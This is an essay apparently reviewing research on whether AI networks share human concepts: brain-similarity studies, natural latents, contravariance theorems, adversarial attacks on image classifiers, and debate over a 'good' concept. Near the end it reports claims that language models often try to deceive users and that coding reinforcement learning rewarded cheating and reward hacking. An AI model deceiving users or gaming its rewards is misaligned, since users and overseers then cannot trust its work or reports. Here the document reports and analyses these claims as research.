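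For another benchmark, monkeys looked at different parts of natural images while electrodes recorded from IT, which produced a map of where in each image a neuron responded. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks from TIMM, a public library of image models. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet on which five people had also been tested in a year-long experiment. 111 networks matched human accuracy and four beat it. Brain similarity again rose and then fell as accuracy increased. EVA-02, a 2023 model with superhuman accuracy, was no more similar to IT than MobileNetV3, a model from 2019.

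The remaining benchmark uses human judgments instead of brain data. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture they thought mattered for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared the resulting maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A network trained to withstand deliberately misleading images matched best, capturing about half the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people less well and often relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

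The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise before it. The trend lines follow the networks with the best scores, and in ClickMe the turning point is the network with the highest score of all. A line can't go up from the highest score, so some decline is almost inevitable. The comparison between EVA-02 and MobileNetV3 avoids this problem, but it shows only a lack of progress over four years, not a decline. Linsley and colleagues also found that neither size nor training data nor architecture explained which of the more accurate networks were closer to IT, which would fit a plateau as well as a decline.

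Gokce and colleagues did find a plateau when they tested over 600 networks, most of them from a collection that varies size and training data in a controlled way. Their eight brain datasets were three sets of electrode recordings from monkeys, two human fMRI datasets, two EEG datasets and one MEG dataset. Brain similarity rose with scale and then levelled off on all eight. Adding training images raised similarity more than adding parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A network modelled on the visual system did well with very little training, but this advantage mostly disappeared once the other networks were trained on enough images.

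They summarised the trend with the curve

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^−α,

where S is brain similarity, X is the amount of training data, parameters or computation, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the results. If A and α are positive, S climbs towards E and never comes back down. So the curve can show a plateau but can't show a fall. However, they also compared it with TIMM networks that they had left out of the fit, including larger ones with different kinds of training, and these followed it fairly well. Among networks trained on labelled images, the more accurate ones still had higher average brain similarity, although the differences became small near the top. This makes a steep fall unlikely, at least on these datasets.

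Gokce and colleagues then tried to get past the plateau by training networks on brain recordings as well as ordinary images. A small vision network's average brain similarity rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Training on one brain dataset usually improved predictions on others, even when they used a different recording method, but by no more than about 0.02. The plateau therefore isn't a hard limit of the architecture. But every architecture they tried showed a slight trade-off between brain similarity and accuracy, as we would expect if the most accurate way to classify images differs slightly from the brain's.

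### A study that found a continuing rise

Shen, Zhao and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Alignment between Brains and AI* (July 2025). They compared 594 vision networks and 36 language models with fMRI recordings from four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. More capable models were more similar to the brain, with a correlation between capability and similarity of 0.53 for vision networks and 0.89 for language models. They compare this to convergent evolution, as when vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes that work like cameras.

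A positive correlation across hundreds of networks doesn't rule out a plateau or even a fall among the best of them. Take six imaginary networks:

| Accuracy | Brain similarity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.48 |
| 85% | 0.47 |

Brain similarity falls steadily after 70%, yet the correlation across all six networks is 0.85. Shen and colleagues report diminishing returns, although they think brain similarity was still rising among the best models.

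Differences between the networks can't explain much of the disagreement, because Shen and colleagues took their vision networks from the TIMM library, as Linsley and colleagues did for much of their work. A more plausible explanation is that Shen and colleagues measured similarity with CKA, whose chance score rises with network width. This should be less of a problem with their roughly 25,000 images per person than in comparisons that use a thousand images.

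A later study, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), suggests that CKA isn't the whole explanation. It used the same fMRI dataset but measured linear predictivity, after reducing every network's output to 300 dimensions so that wider networks wouldn't have an advantage. More accurate vision networks still predicted the brain better, and the networks closest to the brain were also closest to one another. In areas that respond to bodies, the median network reached about 60% of the noise ceiling.

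| Study | Vision networks | Brain data | Measure | Trend with capability or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues | Brain-Score entries and TIMM | Monkey IT neurons | Linear predictivity | Rise, then fall |
| Gokce and colleagues | Over 600, mostly from a controlled collection | Eight monkey and human datasets | Linear predictivity | Rise, then plateau |
| Shen and colleagues | 594 from TIMM | Human fMRI | CKA | Continuing rise |
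| Yu and colleagues | Pretrained vision networks | Human fMRI | Linear predictivity | Rise |

The brain data may explain some of what is left. An fMRI voxel averages over so many neurons that a network could match it by getting broad categories right while missing the finer preferences of single neurons in IT. This can't explain everything either, because Gokce and colleagues found a plateau in both kinds of recording.

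The four studies support an early rise in brain similarity, and the evidence for much smaller gains later is also fairly strong. It is still unclear whether the most accurate vision networks have started to become less brain-like. Even a plateau counts against the expectation that better AI will become steadily more brain-like, because it means recent gains in accuracy have come from something these measures don't capture.

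The correlation of 0.89 for language models is harder to interpret than the one for vision, because the people in the scanner were looking at photographs while the language models were given captions of them. The result may show that better language models represent scenes in a way that fits the brain's response to those scenes, but it doesn't test how people process language.

Shen and colleagues also followed models during training. In the Pythia family of language models, brain similarity levelled off after about 10% of training, when performance on two language tests had reached only about half its final level. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher performance. The timing fits that idea, but it would also fit if the models simply learned the easy, widely shared structure of the data first. Either way, much of the later improvement came with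 little further gain in brain similarity.

### Matching a region without matching the brain

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested 47 vision networks on fMRI recordings from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. As measured by linear predictivity, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did in almost every visual region.

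A network can predict a brain better than another brain can because a recording from one person contains noise, while a network gives the same noise-free output every time. When Höfling and colleagues averaged the recordings of nine people to predict the tenth, the target for networks to match was substantially higher.

They also found that very different networks got nearly the same scores, so they added a stricter test. Each visual region has its own pattern of relations to the others. Activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, closely resembles activity in its neighbour V2 and is less like activity in areas that respond to faces. A network layer that stands in for V1 should show the same pattern. Here is how the test works, with invented scores for how well each row matches four regions in another person's brain:

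| | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Network B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Both networks score 0.9 on V1, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. But network B matches every region about equally well, and its correlation with the top row is only 0.41, compared with more than 0.99 for network A.

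In the real data, these patterns were very consistent from person to person. For six regions they also resembled the brain's physical wiring, as estimated from scans of 1,065 other people. Every network fell short of the brain-to-brain standard. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn by predicting missing parts of videos, had the highest ordinary scores overall but did poorly on the patterns for most regions. (Höfling and colleagues used RSA for their main analysis, because so many networks had already reached the brain-to-brain level on linear predictivity.)

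The results are good evidence that networks organise vision differently from brains, but weaker evidence that they use different concepts, so it is unclear how much they matter for alignment. A network might hold simple and complex visual features together in one layer, while the brain spreads them over several regions. The network would then fail the test even if the brain used every one of those features.

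### Language models and simple explanations

The best-known result on language comes from Schrimpf and colleagues in 2021. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023) reports that Schrimpf's team compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings and found that models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, did best. In one dataset, it accounted for all the variation that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as a sign that the brain may also try to predict the next word. Surprisingly, untrained models with random weights also did well, which led to speculation that their architecture was brain-like.

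Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same three datasets and found much more mundane explanations for most of the earlier results. They focused on fMRI recordings of people reading passages of three or four sentences, with one scan per sentence. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so sentences read close together produce similar scans whatever they mean. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random into training and test sets, so neighbouring sentences from the same passage often ended up in different sets.

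To find out how much this helped, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no information about language, only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were. With the random division, this model beat GPT2-XL and accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. When they kept whole passages together, the GPT2-XL layers that had done best under the random division tended to do worst.

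They kept passages together for the rest of their analysis, in which a sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for 98.4% of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 100% in the other.

For the trained model, they added more information in stages:

| Information available | Share of GPT2-XL's result explained, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
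| Plus fixed word meanings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

A fixed word meaning here is a list of numbers that doesn't change with context, so "mouse" gets the same list whether it means an animal or a computer device. Most of GPT2-XL's similarity to the brain therefore came from information that doesn't require understanding a sentence. GPT2-XL explained only 3–4% of the variation in these recordings in total, before any correction for noise.

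The other two datasets gave no stronger evidence of a match between GPT2-XL and the brain. In recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 81.6% of GPT2-XL's predictive performance. In fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, GPT2-XL predicted brain activity no better than chance. Feghhi and colleagues note that these results might change with much more data from each person, since complex features could then show a clearer advantage over simple ones.

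### Bigger models and wider ones

A larger language model usually produces longer lists of numbers, so the linear map has more chances of including something useful. This makes it hard to tell whether larger models are more brain-like. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, tested this with two fMRI datasets and three reading-time datasets. When they compared 25 trained models in the usual way, larger ones made better predictions on three of the five.

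They then compared each Pythia model with an untrained copy of itself. The untrained copies also improved with size on four of the five datasets. A network with random weights still mixes recent words in its input, and some of the thousands of mixtures it produces will happen to follow the timing of the brain data. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one leaves the contribution of training. This contribution shrank significantly with size in 14 of 20 tests (four depths for each of the five datasets). On three datasets, it fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

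Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may be a worse match for the way people process sentences, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. If a wide random network already captures most of what the linear map can predict, training can add less, even if the larger trained model is just as brain-like as the smaller one. They checked whether the models were reaching the noise ceiling, and mostly they weren't. But one fMRI dataset had about 300 training sentences per person, which may limit the map well before the noise ceiling does. They also split that dataset the way Schrimpf and colleagues did, a method Feghhi and colleagues had criticised.

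Other ways of handling the problem give different answers. Lin and colleagues describe work by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, who took the same number of units from every model and found that size made no difference. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies, found several in which larger models had higher brain similarity, and concluded that the overall evidence supports a link with scale, though not a simple one. One study in their review found that GPT-2 came close to its highest brain similarity after training on 100 million words, an amount a child might encounter. Further training improved its word prediction but not its brain similarity, much like the plateau in vision.

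In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) argues that the scores are not statistical accidents. He compared 19 models trained on text with three similar models trained on proteins, and the protein models showed no brain similarity. This is evidence that architecture and training method alone don't produce a high score. But the protein models never learned English words, so we would also expect this result if word meanings explain most of the score. Parra also found that the similarity remained when he reduced the brain recordings to 50 dimensions. However, he didn't reduce the models' dimensions, so this doesn't answer Lin and colleagues' objection.

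### The same story in three languages

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, avoided the problem of neighbouring scans by always testing the map on a complete ten-minute section that wasn't used to fit it. They used fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers, who each listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. Language models predicted activity in many of the same brain regions in all three groups, so the basic effect doesn't depend on one language or one set of listeners.

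Word meanings again seem to explain the result more than anything specific to modern language models. Fixed word meanings from an older system called FastText predicted brain activity at least as well overall as BERT, a language model that adjusts each word's representation to fit its context. Context did help in 46 of 416 brain regions, where information found in BERT's last layer but not its first improved predictions. But these weren't consistently the regions that neuroscientists associate with understanding context.

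Yang and colleagues also tested whether the order of a model's layers matches the order of processing in the brain. If a model processed sentences as the brain does, its early layers should best predict activity in regions that process sound, and its later layers activity in regions that put together meaning. They found no such progression in any of the three languages, although the layers represented the words quite differently from one another. GPT-2 gave a similar result. A larger model, Mistral, had clearer differences between layers, but these didn't follow the expected order either.

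The study's design limits what can be concluded from this. *The Little Prince* has simple grammar and a simple plot, and the models saw only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average. A harder text with more context might have given BERT a bigger advantage. fMRI is also too slow to follow the processing of individual words, and studies with faster recordings have reported that layers match stages of processing.

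### Training a model to be less brain-like

All of these studies look for correlations. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, instead changed how similar language models were to the brain and measured the effect on the models' abilities. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, with fMRI recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio programme.

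A small add-on learns to predict the brain recordings from the model's representations. Training then changes the model so that the add-on fails, while ordinary language training on the same text preserves the model's ability to predict words. For comparison, other copies of the model went through the same procedure with the brain scans in scrambled order, so they underwent the same disruption but had no real link between text and brain for the training to remove.

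Merlin and Toneva then tested both groups on more than 200 language datasets. The models that had lost their brain similarity did worse overall. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but weaker for GPT-2. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed statistical significance on the Harry Potter data and was inconsistent on the radio stories. Averaged over all the models, the losses in separate areas such as grammar and meaning weren't significant. Models trained to predict the brain better beat the comparison models in every setting, though they didn't always beat the original model.

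This is the best evidence here that whatever brain scores measure in language models is useful to the models. But it doesn't show that the models need to work as a brain does. Feghhi and colleagues found that much of the predictable signal reflects word meanings, so training a model to hide that signal may simply damage its knowledge of what words mean. That would impair any language model, however differently from a brain it worked. A stronger comparison would remove an equal amount of information that is useful for language but doesn't help predict brain activity.

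### From prediction to shared computation

High linear predictivity shows that a network contains information that varies with the brain's responses, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This similarity is useful for many purposes, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information, or that the network and the brain computed it by the same steps. Hours of daylight, for example, predict how much gas a town burns for heating, even though boilers respond to temperature rather than daylight.

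In vision, neuroscientists know roughly which brain areas come earlier and later, so they can check whether a network's layers follow the same order. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that neuroscientists don't have a comparable ordering of brain areas for language. Without one, they have no agreed way to tell whether a language model processes language the way the brain does or just correlates with the brain's activity.

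The scores can also miss alien concepts, because a linear map from network to brain can give a weight close to zero to any unit that doesn't help predict brain activity. If a network kept all its brain-like units and added thousands that track things no person has thought of, its score could stay almost the same. Researchers could look for such additions by predicting the network's units from brain recordings instead. But if they failed to predict a unit, it might be alien, or the recordings might be too coarse to show its human counterpart.

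We also can't infer much about the newest frontier systems from these studies. EVA-02 dates from 2023, the largest language model in Shen and colleagues' comparison had 72 billion parameters, and the largest in Merlin and Toneva's experiment had only one billion. The tests use photographs, short videos, brief passages and simple stories, where people and networks are most likely to share concepts. The strongest systems of late 2026 can work on software for a day or prove new theorems, but nobody has compared their internal activity during such work with a human expert's brain activity.

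## Judging whether shared concepts will last as AI improves

Similarity scores and brain comparisons describe existing networks. Forecasting whether stronger systems will still use human concepts requires a theory of why learners share concepts. Shared concepts should last if they come from the structure of the world, but if they come from training on the same photographs and web pages, developers could lose them by changing how they train.

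Under Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners share concepts mainly because of how the world is structured. Under contravariance theory, the main reason is the difficulty of the task, and under the convergent abstraction hypothesis, it is whatever conditions the learners happen to have in common.

### Temperature as a natural abstraction

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses gas as an example of where to expect concepts that translate between very different minds. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, too many for anyone to track, but someone who measures the temperature in one corner of a closed container can predict quite well the temperature in the opposite corner.

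Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Let Λ be a *latent*, a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, learning about one chunk tells us nothing more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either chunk alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

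Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions when the gas is in equilibrium. Neither condition depends on distances between representations, so rescaling the photo sorter's units, which ruined its similarity scores, would not affect whether the conditions are met.

The theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who could be a person and an AI. It assumes that they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, agree on how to separate the two, and each have a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

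A toy gas shows why. The container is either hot or cold, with equal probability. Each chunk of gas gives a reading of 1 or 2 if the container is cold and 3 or 4 if it is hot, and the readings are independent given the temperature. Alice thinks in terms of "hot" and "cold". Bob has no such concept and remembers the exact reading from the first chunk, which also satisfies mediation. Alice can still translate, because 1 and 2 mean cold and 3 and 4 mean hot. In general, Bob's latent has to carry everything the two chunks have in common, which includes any redundant latent. Redundancy is also necessary to guarantee translation. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice needs a latent that she could recover from either.

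But the translation goes only one way. Alice can't tell from "hot" whether Bob's number is 3 or 4. The theorem therefore implies that natural human concepts can be expressed in an AI's ontology, but people may not be able to express the AI's concepts in their own terms. That would require the AI's latent to be natural too.

Real cases meet the theorem's conditions only approximately. Suppose cold chunks give readings of 1, 2 or 3 and hot ones give 2, 3 or 4. A reading of 2 or 3, which comes up two-thirds of the time, can't distinguish hot from cold, so a single reading reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to an average of 0.67 bits. With 20 readings per chunk, the average falls to about 0.0003 bits, because the chunk's temperature stays uncertain only if every reading is a 2 or 3. The theorem still holds with errors like these. With two chunks, the uncertainty in the translation is at most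 the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. We should therefore expect natural latents where there is plenty of repeated evidence, but many pairs of observations have no natural latent at all.

The theorem also guarantees only that the information is present, not that it is easy to read. An encrypted record of the temperature, for example, determines the temperature but isn't readable. Wentworth and Lorell say that the theorem ensures translation "in principle" and that the agents would still have to work out which words go with which latents.

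The further claim that real systems use natural latents rests partly on intuition. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation and the largest that satisfies redundancy, so a system with limited memory or missing inputs has a reason to track it. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they had already identified most of the likely meanings.

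### Hard tasks with few solutions

In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the *contravariance principle*: the harder the task, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, and so the more alike any two solutions should be. Yamins and Aran Nayebi formalize the principle in *Contravariance Theory* (2026).

They distinguish two ways for a layer in one network to match a layer in another. In *weak alignment*, weighted sums of the first network's units, plus constants, reproduce the second network's units. In *strong alignment*, the individual units correspond one to one, apart from their order and scale. ("Alignment" in these two terms means only a match between networks.)

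The *weak-strong theorem* gives conditions under which the weak kind forces the strong kind. It relies on the simple rule that each unit applies to its total. Under one common rule, the unit passes on a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose network A has two units with totals a and b, while network B's have totals a + b and a − b. The two are weakly aligned before they apply the rule. Afterwards they aren't:

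| a and b | Network A passes on | Network B passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

A weighted sum of A's numbers can reproduce B's first number only if it gives 0 in the last three rows. That forces both weights and the constant to be zero, so the sum is also 0 in the first row, where it should be 2. If two networks match both before and after such a step, their individual units must already correspond, at least the ones the task uses. Braun and colleagues could rearrange representations so freely because their networks were linear and had no such step.

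By the theorem, at least m/d of the units in a layer must have counterparts, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that any network of that design could use there and still do the task as well. For example, if the task needs at least 800 units in a layer of 1,000, at least 80% of the layer's units must have counterparts.

The *zippering theorem* assumes only that two networks match at their final layer and that both are *minimal*, which roughly means that no unit in a layer duplicates the work of others. The match at the final layer then forces the units one layer earlier to correspond, which forces the same in the layer before that, and so on back through the network like a zip. Exceptions make up a vanishing share of possible weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour them, though they haven't ruled it out.

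The proof also works for networks of different widths and depths, as long as their steps can be paired up. This makes differences in architecture a smaller problem than they might seem when applying the result to the networks that companies build. In transformers, the design behind most language models, individual units should correspond inside the parts that compute each layer's update, but they needn't correspond in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its update.

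Minimality is harder to defend, since large networks have far more parameters than they seem to need. Yamins and Nayebi answer that m should be compared with the width of a layer, not the number of parameters. They also note that bigger language models keep getting better at predicting text, which suggests that the extra units are useful. They guess that m/d is moderate or high in practice but haven't measured it. Their answer seems incomplete if m counts the units a task *requires*. If a layer has 10,000 units and a narrower network could do just as well with 500, the theorem guarantees only 5%, even if the larger network uses every unit.

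Another weakness of the version of the theorem for imperfect matches is that mismatches can grow at each layer, and the paper doesn't calculate by how much. If each layer could double them, ten layers would multiply the squared error by about a million, and the theorem would guarantee nothing unless the two networks agreed almost perfectly at the end.

The looser, original principle has better evidence. *Contravariance Theory* cites work by Ann Huang and colleagues in which networks trained on harder tasks developed more similar internal dynamics, even as their weights grew more different. It also cites a comparison of several dozen language models in which layers at the same relative depth arranged inputs similarly across models.

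The theorems' main limitation for a forecast about human concepts is that they compare two solutions to the *same* task. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about different tasks in the same world, where Yamins and Nayebi expect a much looser match. The zip also has to start from matching outputs, and a system that is better than people at something doesn't give the same outputs as they do. Contravariance gives good reason to expect AI systems trained on the same hard task to resemble one another, but it gives reason to expect them to resemble people only where people also do that task, and about as well. This is consistent with the vision networks that overtook human accuracy without becoming any more brain-like.

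### Sharks, dolphins and apples that look like toasters

Sharks and dolphins look alike, although their ancestors were very different, because both had to move fast and efficiently through water. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, proposes that learners likewise end up with the same concepts when they face similar data and pressures. But the shark's shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one, and they look very different.

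On this view, concepts differ in what it takes for a learner to form them. Any learner with limited memory in our universe should find arithmetic and solid objects. Aliens who live at roughly our scale might also share "container" and "obstacle", but they would need to study people to arrive at "chair" or "promise". According to the essay, natural latents are one cause of convergence but probably don't account for most of it. Agreement among similar learners can't show whether a concept comes from the world or from what those learners have in common.

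This distinction matters when conditions change. One reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that it makes no difference, since wings evolved repeatedly only because the physics of flight allows them. But the same physics applies to moles, which have no use for wings because they live underground.

The essay's main example is image classifiers. Standard classifiers agree with people on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make a network confidently classify a picture of an apple as a toaster with changes that people barely notice.

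Such small changes can matter because an attacker can make them add up. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose a network's "toaster" score were a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each number up or down at random by 8/255, or about 0.03, would typically move the score by only 0.17, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who raises every number with a positive weight and lowers all the others would move it by 9.6. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but an attacker can still calculate which way to change each number, change them all slightly, and repeat.

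Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, conclude that the rule a network learns usually but not always matches the rule people use, and that a motivated attacker can seek out the exceptions. Testing on more photographs, even noisy ones, would rarely reveal them. They also note that an attack designed for one network often fools other networks but not people. The networks therefore seem to share something with one another that they don't share with us, and this kind of convergence would not help alignment.

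Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to bring the two rules closer together. People see an object at many distances and degrees of blur, and their eyes are always moving, so the researchers gave their network each picture at four resolutions at once, with added noise and jitter. They had also noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its middle layers still respond mostly as they would to a dog. They therefore had several layers vote on the answer, and combined the votes in a way that stops any one layer from dominating.

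The results looked impressive. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the network still classified about 72% of pictures correctly under a strong automated attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the figure was about 48%. The changes that fooled the network also made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for example, the attack added a dark outline and left the white parts as snow. The LessWrong essay interprets this as showing that networks converge on human-like visual concepts, provided their architecture forces them to be consistent across scales.

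A later test contradicts that interpretation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network with the original code and attacked it more carefully. An attack searches for misleading pictures by following the slope of the network's score. The random noise and the voting rule had made that slope so jagged that the original attack missed misleading pictures even when they were close by. Zhang and colleagues averaged the slope over many random versions of each picture and replaced the vote with a simple mean during the search, then tested the pictures they found on the full network.

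| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 89% | 64% |
| Under the original attack | 62% | 48% |
| Under the stronger attack | 11% | 14% |

The baseline for CIFAR-10 is 62%, not 72%, because they could test only the models that the public code produces. An early version of their report made the defence look even weaker because a bug allowed changes ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and the figures here are the corrected ones, from 100 test pictures per dataset.

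Some of the attacker's successful changes made sense to people and others didn't. Zhang and colleagues conclude that changes people can interpret don't reliably show that a network is robust, and an older defence had failed in the same way. If an attacker can alter a picture as much as they like, making the network classify it as a cat does produce something that looks like a cat. But when the changes to an ordinary photograph are small, the network still separates cats from dogs in ways no person would.

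So the essay no longer has its example of an architectural change that makes a network's concepts human-like. This somewhat strengthens its broader claim that shared concepts are fragile, because even a network that seemed to share ours disagreed with people once someone searched properly for disagreements. Such networks may still contain a human-like concept somewhere but use it poorly in producing the final answer. The dog-like middle layers hint at that, but the stronger attack also fooled a vote that included middle layers.

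### How much two learners need to have in common

*Abstractions are not Natural*, another LessWrong essay, argues more directly against the natural abstraction hypothesis. It claims that learners share concepts only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Once all these conditions are added, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that similar systems are similar.

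The essay gives the example of a system with a black-and-white camera, which won't form the concept "blue". To show how goals affect concepts, it describes a 6-by-6 grid of pixels that a player can turn black or white. One system scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for a white rim around a black centre. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second "rim" and "centre", even though they have the same senses and environment. A third system with unlimited memory could list what to do at each of the 36 pixels without forming any such concept.

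A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that only the environment has to be similar. A system with different senses just has to be more capable before it converges. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they developed concepts for both. Constraints and goals can also differ, as long as they reward general ability, and if systems failed to converge in that case, it would count as refuting the hypothesis. A system could avoid natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. It has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation.

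Another commenter put both players on the same board. Each has to predict what the other will do, so the first player has a reason to learn "rim" and "centre". This is probably the best reply for our purposes, since an AI that works among people has to predict people. But it shows only that the first player would *have* the concepts. That player still scores points for the top half, so "rim" plays no part in its goal.

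The replies also make the hypothesis harder to test. If convergence is expected only once a system is generally capable, then a weak image classifier that confuses apples with toasters is not evidence against the hypothesis, and the networks in most published comparisons are not strong evidence for it.

Physicists calculate the entropy of a gas by dividing its possible states into cells and counting them, but classical physics doesn't fix the size of the cells. So even in the gas example, observers with other instruments might settle on other concepts, though this seems unlikely for temperature. Changing the size of the cells only adds a constant to the entropy, and temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy, so the constant drops out. Differences between observers are a more serious problem for the theorem's assumption that both agents divide the world into the same two parts.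 A person and an AI would probably both distinguish the left half of a container from the right, but it is less obvious that they would both separate a promise from the circumstances in which someone made it.

Ramidi and Scharp also raised the problem that the training data come from human activity, so shared concepts may reflect people and not just the world. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people designed the instruments that produce them.

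Alignment researchers arguably don't need to care where shared concepts come from, as long as the systems they work on keep learning from human data. But the sharing then depends on how companies currently train their models, and companies are free to change that.

### From human text to reinforcement learning

Developers have already begun to train AI systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, such as code that passes its tests, instead of training it to predict what a person wrote. The theories differ on how this should affect the concepts that AI systems share with humans.

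| What changes | Natural abstraction | Contravariance | Convergent abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Little effect if the new data cover the same parts of the world | Little effect if the task stays the same and stays hard | Concepts that depended on the old data may go |
| Architecture | Little effect | Little effect if layers are close to minimal | Possibly a large effect |
| Training pressure | Little effect on generally capable systems | A new task has new solutions, which networks trained on it will share | Possibly a large effect |

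If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks should preserve concepts like "object" and "cause" and may sharpen them. Concepts about people should last as long as the AI system has to deal with people. Training on a narrow set of tasks is riskier, because a system can do those tasks with only some of the natural abstractions.

Contravariance suggests that systems trained on the same difficult rewards should increasingly resemble one another, because few solutions work. But if people don't do the task, or do it much worse, those solutions could all be alien to us. Learning to predict human text at least requires a system to reproduce something people do.

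The convergent abstraction hypothesis implies the most pessimistic view of the change. Human text is part of the shared environment that keeps concepts like "promise" stable, and reinforcement learning makes that text less important. Reinforcement learning also adds strong optimisation, much as the attacker did with the apple. A system rewarded for whatever its training counts as "helpful" will tend to find the cases where that differs from what people mean by the word. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* calls the prospect of more reinforcement learning "scary" for this reason.

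Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned human concepts from text. Reinforcement learning may therefore change which of these concepts guide the model's behaviour before it changes which concepts the model has. To compare the two views, researchers could choose one concept and, at several points during reinforcement learning, find the inputs that activate it most strongly and ask people whether they are still good examples of it. The convergent view predicts that the examples would get stranger, while the natural view predicts that they would stay recognisable if the concept is a natural one.

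### Whether "good" is a shared concept

It matters whether moral concepts are natural, more like temperature, or only convergent, more like the classifier's apple. Some people think Claude Opus 3, a 2024 Anthropic model, learned a fairly general concept of goodness in training. If that concept is natural, according to the LessWrong essay, handing decisions over to AI systems looks safer, and training a model away from the concept might even do harm. If it is only convergent, the model's idea of "good" could match ours in a huge number of ordinary cases but fail once someone relies on it heavily.

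Davidad and Alfour (2026) take opposite sides in *Dialogue*. Davidad, an AI safety researcher, believes that the leading models grasped a natural abstraction of good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, because learning and correcting nearly all human concepts is the most efficient way to become capable. He grants that the models don't act on it reliably and often try to deceive their users. He partly blames reinforcement learning for coding, which he thinks rewarded cheating and brought out a side of the models that cheats. If he is right, reinforcement learning has left the concept intact but made the models less likely to act on it.

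Gabriel Alfour replies that no human or machine has found such an abstraction. He argues that human morals work in situations close to everyday experience but fail in those far from it, and that language models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people ask. He also thinks that a model can learn what people believe about goodness more easily than it can learn what goodness is.

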